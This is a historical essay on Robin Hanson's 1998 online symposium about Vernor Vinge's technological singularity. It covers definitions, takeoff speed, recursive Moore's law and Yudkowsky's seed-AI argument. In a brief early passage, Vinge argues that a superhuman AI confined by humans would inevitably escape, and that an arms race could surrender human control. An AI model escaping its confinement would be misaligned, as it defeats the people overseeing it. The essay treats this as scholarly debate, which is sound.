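# The 1998 Online Symposium on Vernor Vinge's Singularity Concept

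## How the symposium was organised and what Vinge had claimed

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, used the phrase "technological singularity" to mean the creation of superhuman intelligence and the less understandable progress that follows. Superhuman intelligence here means a mind or system well beyond human intellect, whether a machine, a computer network, an enhanced person or some combination of people and machines. Vinge set out the idea in a 1993 essay. Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise it. Thirteen wrote comments, Vinge replied to each, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join the argument on a public email list. Few of the commenters doubted that superhuman intelligence would come, but they disagreed about how fast the world would change afterwards and whether people could foresee or understand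 any of it.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and gave up his professorship in 2000 to become a full-time writer, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He had published science fiction since 1965. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* reports that he adapted the word "singularity" from physics and used it at least as early as 1983, in an opinion piece. He set out the idea in full ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.

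In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth and named four routes to it. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. The links between people and computers might grow so close that the combination counts as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge thought that networks and interfaces, which he grouped as Intelligence Amplification, were probably an easier route than pure AI because they start from a mind that already works.

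Vinge based his dates on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. The best-known example of this trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprinted the essay with notes from 2003, in which he still called that range reasonable.

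Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine expected machines to match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to his own window. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short. At one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take about 66 years. But Vinge thought that if the minority was right, hardware progress might level off before anyone could automate the design work needed for further progress, and then there might never be a singularity.

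Software was the other weak point in Vinge's forecast. He expected many false starts in the programming, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. By 2003 he regarded software as the strongest argument against his forecast, and half-jokingly stated it as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the best achievable effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Under this rule, exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear gains in what programs can do, rather than runaway growth.

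Vinge drew on the British mathematician I. J. Good for his account of runaway machine improvement. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

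Much of this argument follows from the definition. A machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at design, so at least one round of improvement should follow. But an explosion also requires that the difficulty of further improvements not grow faster than the designers' intelligence. The passage Vinge quoted contains no argument on that point, and Hanson based much of his criticism on this omission.

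Vinge accepted Good's reasoning but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also distinguished his idea from that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered the superhuman mind the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

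Vinge drew his two most contested conclusions from this. The first was that greater minds would drive much faster progress, chiefly because they could simulate possible actions much faster, and that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye". The second was that nobody could see past the event. Science-fiction writers had felt this first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their careful extrapolations reached it within decades.

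Two terms from Vinge's essay recur throughout the later debate. Weak superhumanity is a human-type mind that runs faster, while strong superhumanity is thinking of a higher quality. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years, which he doubted would produce any human insight. Eric Drexler, the leading theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and inspecting their results in safety. Vinge thought humans could not confine even the weak form. He asked the reader to imagine being held prisoner by people who think a million times more slowly, and argued that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out.

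Vinge also did not think that governments could forbid the technology. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He thought people could still influence the starting conditions, but admitted that, as with starting an avalanche, the right push might be hard to identify.

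### The exchange

Hanson (1998) wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the idea had already been the topic of thousands of conversations, but that these ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point for long. He wanted a proper critical examination and chose to hold it on the Extropians email list. The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, an early organisation of transhumanists, who want to use science and technology to carry human life beyond its present biological form. Its members constantly discussed uploading and nanotechnology. Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer, where it could run faster. Nanotechnology, in the strong sense that list members favoured, means building things molecule by molecule with machines that can assemble almost anything.

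Hanson asked for comments of up to 1,500 words. He had thirteen by 17 August, when he announced the debate in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998). Vinge's replies were due by the start of September.

Three of the thirteen were science fiction writers: Gregory Benford, also a physicist; David Brin; and the Australian Damien Broderick, who had published a book on the singularity, *The Spike*, the year before. Nick Bostrom and Max More were philosophers, and More had co-founded the Extropy Institute. Michael Nielsen was a pioneer of quantum computing. Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist, had worked at MIT, and Anders Sandberg later became a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, had included himself on the list of invitees and also wrote a comment. The remaining four were Peter McCluskey, who used his comment to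 propose a new name for the concept; Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist; Damien Sullivan, who posted from a Caltech address; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called himself a cognitive engineer.

The people who did not comment were also distinguished. They included Good, even though his own argument was at issue, as well as Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson, and two founding figures of AI and robotics, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec. Gunther Stent, a biologist who had forecast an end to progress and whom Vinge discussed in the essay, did not comment either. Nor did the economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian, which left Hanson as the only professional economist among the thirteen commenters. Most of the thirteen already took such futures seriously, so the balance of opinion among them may not reflect wider opinion.

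The open debate began on 6 September. In *Singularity discussion has begun* (1998), Hanson said he would both edit and participate, and he asked people to settle on a few central issues, state their claims clearly before arguing about them, and bring evidence. Vinge had warned him that teaching might make his answers slow or brief. Hanson later selected 15 posts by eight writers for the web. Four are his own, and two are Vinge's, which Hanson relayed to the list.

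The plea for focus did not work very well. On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He treated everything else as scenarios, some likelier than others and not all consistent. "O.K. Uncle," Hanson answered the same day. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and analysis to defend, and now it seemed that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were not part of the concept. Hanson's irritation is understandable, because the speed and the opaque wall are central to the 1993 essay. But Vinge was not making a late retreat, since he had opened his written replies with the same two points.

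Most later readers have read the symposium in a shortened form. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments and dropped those of Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky, who was the most fervent believer of the thirteen commentators. The chapter has a note on where to find Vinge's replies online but does not include them, so it also leaves out the ones in which he gave ground.

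### Several claims under one word

Part of the trouble was the word itself, and Bostrom tackled it head-on. He found at least three separate things that people had called "the singularity":

- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

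Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, and asked which of them belonged to the definition of the singularity. If superhuman AI arrived and change became extremely fast, but the results turned out to be predictable, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

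Vinge's replies largely clarify what he had claimed. He wrote that verticality was just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. His two points amount to the second of Bostrom's claims, widened to cover enhanced people and networks, and a mild version of the third, in which progress becomes harder to understand but not completely opaque. He also continued to defend the strong version of unknowability, but as an intuition for which he had no "killer argument".

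One can accept some of these claims without the others. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but he did not think it would be a singularity, because human designers would still have to work out every complex machine. Vinge agreed. One can also accept superintelligence and deny Verticality, as More did, or accept both and doubt Unpredictability, as Bostrom did.

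Sandberg had sorted the meanings of "singularity" differently, in remarks that Broderick reported in his comment. In the Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable through augmentation or uploading. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on, the same idea as Bostrom's Unpredictability. The Inflexion Point, which has no counterpart in Bostrom's scheme, is the place on an S-shaped curve of progress where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. It conflicts with the popular picture of the singularity as a curve that rises ever faster.

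Vinge said that the Prediction Horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey. He had in mind the singularities of mathematics and general relativity, where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, though nothing has to become infinite. McCluskey thought the mathematical overtones encouraged apocalyptic thinking and suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge conceded that the hint of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity", and he rather liked the alternative, apart from its own religious associations.

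Those associations bothered several commenters. Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence. He listed Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasts of the 1950s and the space colonists of the 1970s as its modern branches, and said bright people had put their faith in each. Broderick thought it a pity that the forecast dates fell so close to those of the superstitious, and wondered whether the idea was a cargo cult. He also passed on Sandberg's warning that the Transcension is the most dangerous of the three meanings, because discussions of it tend to stop at "we cannot predict anything", much as a religious believer stops at the will of God.

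Neither Broderick nor Brin thought that resembling a religion made a forecast false, and it does not. Broderick went on to defend the prospect of indefinitely long life. Brin said he believed in a coming singularity because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He saw three possible futures: a leap to a wiser and more knowledgeable society, self-destruction, or a retreat into a traditional order that discourages risky exploration. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, he argued, so wisdom had to spread faster. That is a reason to hope for the leap, but it does little to show that the leap is likelier than self-destruction. Vinge found self-destruction all too plausible, and added that his own version of the leap did not rule out the end of humanity. He also admitted suspecting that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner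 needs".

Porter proposed organising the disagreements by collecting every scenario, including those without a singularity, and identifying the assumptions that separate them. Each assumption would be treated as the answer to a question, and each question would become an axis of a large table. Each cell would represent one possible set of answers, and an empty cell would mark a future that nobody had yet thought through. He also wanted explicit models of intelligence enhancement, based on an assumed relation between how hard it is to become smarter and the resources of whoever is trying, though he added "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Vinge liked the table and said that a science-fiction writer could find a story in almost every cell. Nobody filled it in during the two weeks, and as the debate closed Porter joked that he had found out what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities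 and flipping a coin.

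## Vinge's case for an early and fast transition

Vinge told the other commenters that he expected the transition to be "superfast", although neither of the two points to which he reduced his position includes a claim about speed. His main argument for a fast transition compares how quickly animals, people and machines can test a new idea.

### The argument from faster simulation

Natural selection tests a new trait through the survival or death of the animals that have it, which takes a generation. Vinge described the world in this case as its own simulator, which can run no faster than events themselves. People can instead imagine the result of an action before trying it, and in 1993 Vinge estimated that they solve many problems this way thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Computers would run such simulations faster still. In his 1998 reply to Bostrom, which Hanson quoted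 on the email list in *Singularity* (1998), Vinge thought it plausible that this speedup would have "the appearance of 'Verticality' over the human phase".

The words "over the human phase" strengthen the argument, because whether change seems sudden depends on how fast the observer can adapt. Human history took tens of thousands of years, but for a species that adapts only by natural selection, cities and guns arrived almost at once. If machines gained a similar advantage over people, their progress might seem gradual to them but sudden to people. Vinge also argued in 1993 that faster progress would include the creation of still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. In 1998 he imagined one or two phases after the machines, though he called this "a frail and indefensible conjecture".

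The programmer Hal Finney defended the argument in a post that Hanson later included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Finney pointed out that computer simulations can be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a person can hold in mind, as well as faster. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which could examine billions of positions with perfect accuracy. He also suspected that simulation tools below some threshold are too primitive to affect the overall rate of progress, which would explain why decades of improving computers had not yet visibly accelerated it.

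All this makes it reasonable to expect faster progress once machines do the thinking, but it doesn't establish how much faster, and Vinge gave no rate. He also named no measure of progress, so it is unclear whether the number of inventions, the size of the economy, or the intelligence of the machines would rise vertically. Hanson interpreted the argument as a claim that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He offered two historical counterexamples and added that even if the claim were true, Vinge would still need to say how much progress a given gain in speed produces.

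Finney proposed comparing the total computing power of machines with that of human brains, and thought problem-solving ability might grow roughly in step with the total. Hanson replied that at the rates of the time, this implied a doubling about every two years. The total would then grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which is extraordinarily fast for any economy but far slower than a transition that takes hours.

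Another gap is that a simulation is only as good as the knowledge that goes into it. The climber can picture the branch breaking because people have seen branches break. When nobody knows how something behaves, somebody has to run an experiment, and physical processes limit how fast experiments can go. Suppose that a research project spends nine-tenths of its time on thinking and one-tenth on physical tests. Infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster. A hard takeoff therefore requires either that most of the relevant work needs no new experiments or that machines make experiments much faster. Software research may meet the first condition better than medicine or manufacturing.

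Vinge's case does not require anything to become infinite, as he had already said in a 1997 interview with Natasha Vita-More, which More later quoted in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. A very steep but finite curve would be enough to displace humans from their central role.

### Why he expected it soon

The argument about simulation concerns what happens once superhuman minds exist. Vinge based his date for their arrival on the steady improvement of computer hardware and on estimates of the brain's computing power. Chislenko objected that people in every period pay most attention to whatever trend is about to peak, because it is the hottest at the time. Vinge agreed that this was generally true, but he thought hardware deserved special attention because powerful computation might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. If it did not, he expected people to become enthusiastic about other things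 while progress continued "along circumscribed paths".

He was also confident because there were several possible routes. If AI research failed, networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology might still succeed. This is a good argument as long as the routes can fail independently. But Vinge said that three of the four depend on better hardware, and in 2003 he added that the biological route does too, indirectly. A stall in computing would therefore hurt all four.

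### Three outcomes and a ranking

On 16 September, ten days into the debate, Hanson relayed a post in which Vinge divided possible futures into three groups for planning purposes (*Singularity*, 1998). In the first, which he called the null, the singularity does not happen or nobody can recognise it. The others are a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff, in which it takes years to a century. Vinge gave different figures in 2003, when he described a hard takeoff as lasting a few hundred hours, or about two weeks, and a soft one as lasting decades or perhaps more than a century.

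Vinge thought that AI had a high possibility of a hard takeoff. Intelligence Amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive, and it might "sneak up on us" from research that the public did not think relevant. He had not dismissed Bostrom's upload scenario either. Uploading avoids most people's reasons for thinking machine intelligence impossible, since it copies a mind that already works. In its most conservative form, it would produce only weak superhumanity, because the copies would think faster but not more deeply.

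Vinge then ranked the outcomes as if he were betting, which he called "really foolish", and gave the date and time of his estimate to the second:

1. A very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence Amplification, tied with "Metaman".

Metaman comes from a 1993 book by Gregory Stock, who described humanity and its technology as merging into a single global organism. Vinge expected a "gentle" takeoff in that case. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this version had happened centuries ago.

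Vinge used the term fine-grained distribution to mean intelligence arising from huge numbers of small connected processors, rather than from one large machine. He explained the idea more fully in a conference talk, *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012), in which he asked the audience to imagine a microprocessor in every manufactured object. None of the processors would be very capable, but each could identify and locate itself and communicate with its neighbours, and many could sense their surroundings or act on them. He called the ensemble "digital gaia" and said that reality would in a sense wake up, but he feared that it would then be about as stable as the financial markets.

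Vinge did not explain in 1998 why this route should be the fastest. One possible reason is that the hardware would already be in place everywhere, so a software change could take effect without anybody building anything. But he seems to have been unsure about its speed. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given to computer engineers, he used the distributed scenario to illustrate a soft takeoff, in which people might have time to plan and to create good feeling with the new entities.

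The ranking is also weaker support for a hard takeoff than its top item suggests. Vinge gave no probabilities, so the top item could have been well below even odds. He ranked no singularity as the second most likely outcome, and one of the two tied for third was gentle. Pure AI, the route he most associated with a hard takeoff, is not among the four outcomes he named.

### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law

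Vinge made the case for the second outcome himself because he felt that sceptics of human-level AI had received little hearing in the symposium. In his reply to More, he imagined an analyst in 2050 who has to explain why it was obvious all along that none of this could happen. The analyst's explanation is Murphy's Counterpoint, the logarithmic rule that Vinge later added to his essay.

Under this rule each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount to what the software can do. Suppose that a system today has an effectiveness of 10, that each doubling adds 1, and that hardware doubles every two years:

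| Years from now | Hardware power, compared with today | Software effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | about 1,000 times | 20 |
| 40 | about 1 million times | 30 |
| 60 | about 1 billion times | 40 |

The first doubling of hardware improves the software by 10 percent. After sixty years another doubling improves it by only 2.5 percent.

These figures are based on the assumption that hardware improves at a constant pace whatever the software can do. Good's intelligence explosion instead depends on better software speeding up hardware design. If a system twice as effective halves the time hardware takes to double, effectiveness would double about every fourteen years, instead of taking twenty years for the first doubling and forty for the second. The rule therefore allows for accelerating progress, but on these numbers it excludes a hard takeoff unless the feedback is far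 stronger than I have assumed.

Vinge did not claim that the rule was true. He called his own wording "a bungle" because he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software. His 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* was more specific about how failure might unfold. In its scenario, software projects fail ever more spectacularly as they try to exploit better hardware. Customers then stop paying for hardware that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow their schedules. Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials eventually stagnates too, partly because it had relied on each new generation of computers. Vinge named this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

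In 1998 Vinge also proposed that people could tell which future was coming by watching the methods used to build the largest systems. Software disasters would not settle the question, because some would happen in any case. If programming remained "software engineering", with deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If builders of very powerful systems turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches, the singularity was likely on its way, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. He thought people would accept such unpredictability in large and complex enough systems, even where lives were at stake, because they had relied on animals before. His example was Lassie.

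Today's leading AI systems fit this description fairly well. They are neural networks, which Vinge listed among the biological models in his 2005 talk to engineers. In the same talk, he described programming as an exercise in "training/teaching". Developers choose the network's structure and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. Nobody writes the rules it uses to answer a question, and the developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Vinge's timing was not far off either. His ten to fifteen years ended in 2013, and a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest in 2012, although the technology mostly spread later.

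The match is imperfect because training mostly uses calculus to find small improvements, rather than mutation and selection, and much ordinary engineering surrounds the network. Still, by Vinge's test, the world has moved away from the future he ranked second. The test can't be used to distinguish a hard takeoff from a soft one, because trained systems might improve over decades as easily as over days.

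### The hope for a soft takeoff

Vinge expected a fast transition but hoped for a soft takeoff, which he told More "would be ever so much safer". A soft takeoff would give people time to think about what superhuman minds might be like, and he called such thinking "a matter of life and death" in that case.

Vinge most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race. Sandberg had discussed physical disasters, and Vinge agreed that even the use of weapons of mass destruction would probably do little to stop technical progress. He made an exception for two nations with rival military programs for superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. Each side would spy on the other with steadily better technology. The race would then be compressed into its final hours, when both sides would take very big chances. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. In his 2003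 notes he added that the rivals might surrender all human control and judgment to some very destructive goals.

This danger follows from Vinge's own view that bans are futile. If whoever abstains loses to somebody who does not, rival governments also have a reason not to slow down. Vinge did not resolve this problem. He doubted that a crash government program would help much, and in the 1997 interview he recalled large sums spent on forcing the pace of technology with unsatisfactory results. That makes a military project less likely to succeed, but it would not stop governments from trying.

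In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge recommended Intelligence Amplification, which might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. It might not slow the transition, but it could allow some thoughtful control. Since nobody could ban secret military work on it, he wanted public research to be strongly encouraged and as many people as possible to benefit. He also took seriously an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who thought enhanced people might be more dangerous than machines because humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" from evolution.

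### Was Hanson's complaint fair?

By the second day of the debate, Hanson had identified timing as the central issue. He had few other objections once Vinge softened "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable". He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of further technical progress might produce superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to imagine. Vinge, however, seemed to expect the minds within decades and the transformed world a few years later. Hanson thought Vinge's acknowledgement of a slower transition showed that he was reasonable but did not replace an analysis in favour of the fast one.

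Hanson tried to keep the list to this question. On 11 September he explained that singularity discussions usually break up into lists of possibilities, so no single view gets enough criticism. He had therefore focused on the person most associated with the word. He had even declined to answer Bostrom's analysis of nanotechnology and uploads because, he said, Vinge had disavowed it. Five days later Vinge wrote that he had not disavowed it. Within the hour, in *Singularity* (1998), Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle" and complained that Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend" his opinions about timing. He compared Vinge to Drexler, who in Hanson's view had done the same with nanotechnology.

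I think the complaint was fair with regard to speed. Hanson had asked what exactly Vinge was claiming, and Vinge answered with a ranking in which he put a very hard takeoff first without giving a reason. In his last post, on 19 September, Vinge discussed whether "horizon" would be a better word than "singularity" and did not mention timing.

It was less fair about the date. Vinge had published a range of years, explained the hardware trend behind it, and described in his replies what failure would look like and how to recognize it early, which is more than most forecasters do. He didn't have to make speed part of his definition, but readers of the 1993 essay could reasonably expect him to defend his forecast of a fast transition.

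### What Vinge said later

Vinge kept to his dates for the rest of his life. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), given at an AI conference, he said that friends kept asking him whether things were on schedule, and that he told them yes, he still expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, barring catastrophe. He acknowledged that the basis for this was weak. In the 2012 talk he called both Moore's law and the estimates of the brain's computing power "highly dubious" numbers for this purpose, and said that the lack of any good idea of the necessary software made matters worse. That same summer, Danaylov's *The Singularity and Schools* (2012) quoted him as saying that he was still where he had been in 1993.

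Vinge eventually gave a little more of the argument for speed that Hanson had wanted. In September 2005 he suggested that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors, and he considered it plausible and even likely. In an *IEEE Spectrum* essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". He based this partly on the rise of humans among the animals, as before, and partly on fast malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003.

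The Slammer worm is better evidence for a fast transition than the analogy with evolution, because it provides a rate. But that rate measures how quickly a finished program copied itself to machines that were already connected, and Slammer did not become more capable as it spread. A superhuman program could perhaps spread as fast, but Slammer's rate does not indicate how long a program would take to become superhuman.

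Vinge later came to expect a somewhat gentler transition. In 2010 he compared the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, when many complex forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago, and thought a similar variety of minds might arise over decades. In 2012 he saw a good chance that the first superhuman intelligence would be humanity together with the internet, which is close to the Metaman scenario he had ranked joint third in 1998. He pointed to projects in which volunteers took 100 hours to analyse astronomical data, a task the organisers had expected to take a year. Because people would be part of such an intelligence, he hoped it could guide the other developments safely.

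In April 2018, Vinge told the consultancy Roland Berger in *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018) that, if superhuman intelligence is possible at all, he would be surprised if it had not arrived by 2030. He said only a catastrophe that ended civilisation could prevent or postpone it, which left little room for the software failures he had once ranked second. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) reported that he died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79.

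## Yudkowsky's case for runaway self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen during the debate, made the argument for rapid change that Hanson could not get from Vinge. On 17 September, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth, meaning sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied the same day that plenty of people off the list agreed with him, including Moravec and Drexler, and that he did not care about economic growth. He was predicting a machine with a billion times a human's raw power.

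### A slow stage and a fast one

In his comment, Yudkowsky divided the singularity into two stages. The first, Horizon, begins when an enhanced person or a specialised machine surpasses ordinary humans in at least one area. Progress speeds up and society comes under strain, which can go on for a generation. Eventually somebody writes a seed AI, a program that may start out far less capable than a person but can improve its own design. Each improved version then makes further improvements. Yudkowsky called this second stage Transcend and thought all of it could take "a fraction of a second".

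The stages differ in speed because they involve different loops. In the first, people invent a technology that makes people smarter, and the smarter people then invent a better one. In another post to the same thread, Yudkowsky called this a two-stage cycle with a long takeoff time. The surgical methods he had in mind needed years of preparation and worked fully only if they began in infancy. A seed AI is both the designer and the thing it designs, so its loop has a single step and runs at the speed of a computer. He therefore expected AI to get there before enhanced humans.

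### The recursive Moore's law calculation

Hanson could find numbers for Yudkowsky's case only in an older essay on Yudkowsky's website, *Staring Into the Singularity*. He quoted the passage containing them on 18 September and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth.

The calculation starts from the observation that computer speed doubles about every two years, with human researchers doing the work. Suppose that computers reach human equivalence, which the essay put at around 2035 on the old trend, and that they take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months:

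| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Speed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 16 times |
| 10th | about 1.4 days | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | about 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

The doubling times of 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... years add up to four years. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into that period, and computing power goes to infinity at the end of it. A later version of the essay, quoted in Papworth (2005), *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, gave 2021 as the date.

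The arithmetic is right, but it only works if every doubling needs the same two years of thought. Two years earlier, Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, had asked for an argument on this point and added that computer power is not the same as smartness. Suppose each doubling needs r times as much thought as the one before. If r is below 2, the total time is 4/(2 − r) years, which is eight years when r is 1.5 and forty when r is 1.9. If r is exactly 2, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel, and each doubling always takes two years, as in ordinary Moore's law, while if r is above 2, progress slows down.

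Manufacturing is a separate problem. By the tenth doubling, the computers would have to design, build and install a new generation of chips in a day and a half.

Hanson tested the assumption against history. He was unsure whose computation was supposed to determine the rate of improvement, so he tried two readings. If it was all of humanity's, hardware should have been improving throughout the long period of population growth before computers existed. The population had also tripled since 1930 without a matching change in hardware doubling times. If it was only the computation done in hardware research, doubling times should have shortened over the previous half century in proportion to the number of researchers, and he did not think they had. He asked whether anyone had figures, which economists later collected. He also doubted that many more researchers could have sped up progress much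 in 1700, or that doubling the number of people working on hardware the next year would halve the doubling time.

Some of this criticism does not apply. Doubling the number of researchers is different from making each of them think twice as fast, because adding people also adds coordination and duplicated work. But the half-century comparison is relevant to r, because if a growing research effort produced only a constant doubling time, each doubling took more thought than the last.

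Damien Sullivan raised a different objection to the calculation. Yudkowsky had described Moore's law as the achievement of "constant, unenhanced minds", but Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. He doubted that anyone could have built the chips of 1998 without their predecessors, at least not in two years. So computers had been helping to improve computers for decades, and the result was steady exponential growth. He could see machines taking over the work humans still did, but saw no reason why growth would then be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

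One answer to Sullivan, which Yudkowsky did not give at the time, is that people's speed limits the whole loop while they do any essential part of the job, and the loop could behave differently once people were no longer involved. Yudkowsky replied instead that he had written the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that recursive Moore's law was not a plausible scenario, and that nothing justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He nonetheless called the scenario a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

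The scenario can't really be both an illustration, which may be unrealistic, and a least case, which has to be defensible. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, replied that his and Sullivan's criticisms suggested the scenario was greatly optimistic in other respects. The day before, Yudkowsky had called the argument from Moore's law "specious" unless it came from a computing researcher who could explain how to reach a given level. He later wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law.

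### Large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky did want to defend his argument about software. It began with an objection from More, who had no doubt that human-level AI would come but doubted that drastically superintelligent thinkers would follow immediately. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. On 8 September, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted that a seed AI would develop through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Part of his evidence was the history of AI, which he saw as a few big wins among a great many failures.

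Hanson argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, somebody should be able to write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was very far from true, he concluded that progress depends on many small insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate.

He also used one of Yudkowsky's own examples, EURISKO, to argue against him. This program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat devised rules of thumb and could apply them to its own rules of thumb, which made it the closest anyone had come to building a seed AI. But Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big gains. He had moved on to CYC, a project to enter enormous numbers of everyday facts into a computer by hand.

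Yudkowsky took up the challenge on 10 September and wrote out his big wins in a sentence each:

- HEARSAY II, a speech-understanding program: use many little procedures that respond to shared data and modify it, in place of a hierarchy.
- David Marr's theory of vision: extract simple features from the pixels, then build complex features from the simple ones.
- Neural nets: capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.
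- Copycat, a program that makes analogies: build an analogy from smaller features, and let the links between the high-level ones hold it together.
- EURISKO: rules of thumb that work in any domain can also work on themselves.

He compared these with general relativity, whose central idea also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. He counted it as one very complex insight, not a pile of small ones. Lenat had achieved a major success with a big insight and then failed when he relied on small ones.

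The list passes half of the test by showing that important ideas can be short, but nobody becomes a good AI programmer by reading it. General relativity also takes years of study, which is close to what Hanson meant by accumulated small insights. Yudkowsky also cited new work by the biologist H. Allen Orr, who found that adaptation involves a few major mutations and many more minor ones. That result fits Hanson's view about as well as Yudkowsky's.

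McCluskey (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, did not think the wins were big. He noted that neural-net research had started in the 1940s and that it was still hard to prove it had helped. In his view, Marr had changed how researchers thought but had no sudden effect on the vision software people used, and the three programs were not worth serious consideration. If advances like these produced the singularity, he wrote, it would take "a century or so" for the average person to notice.

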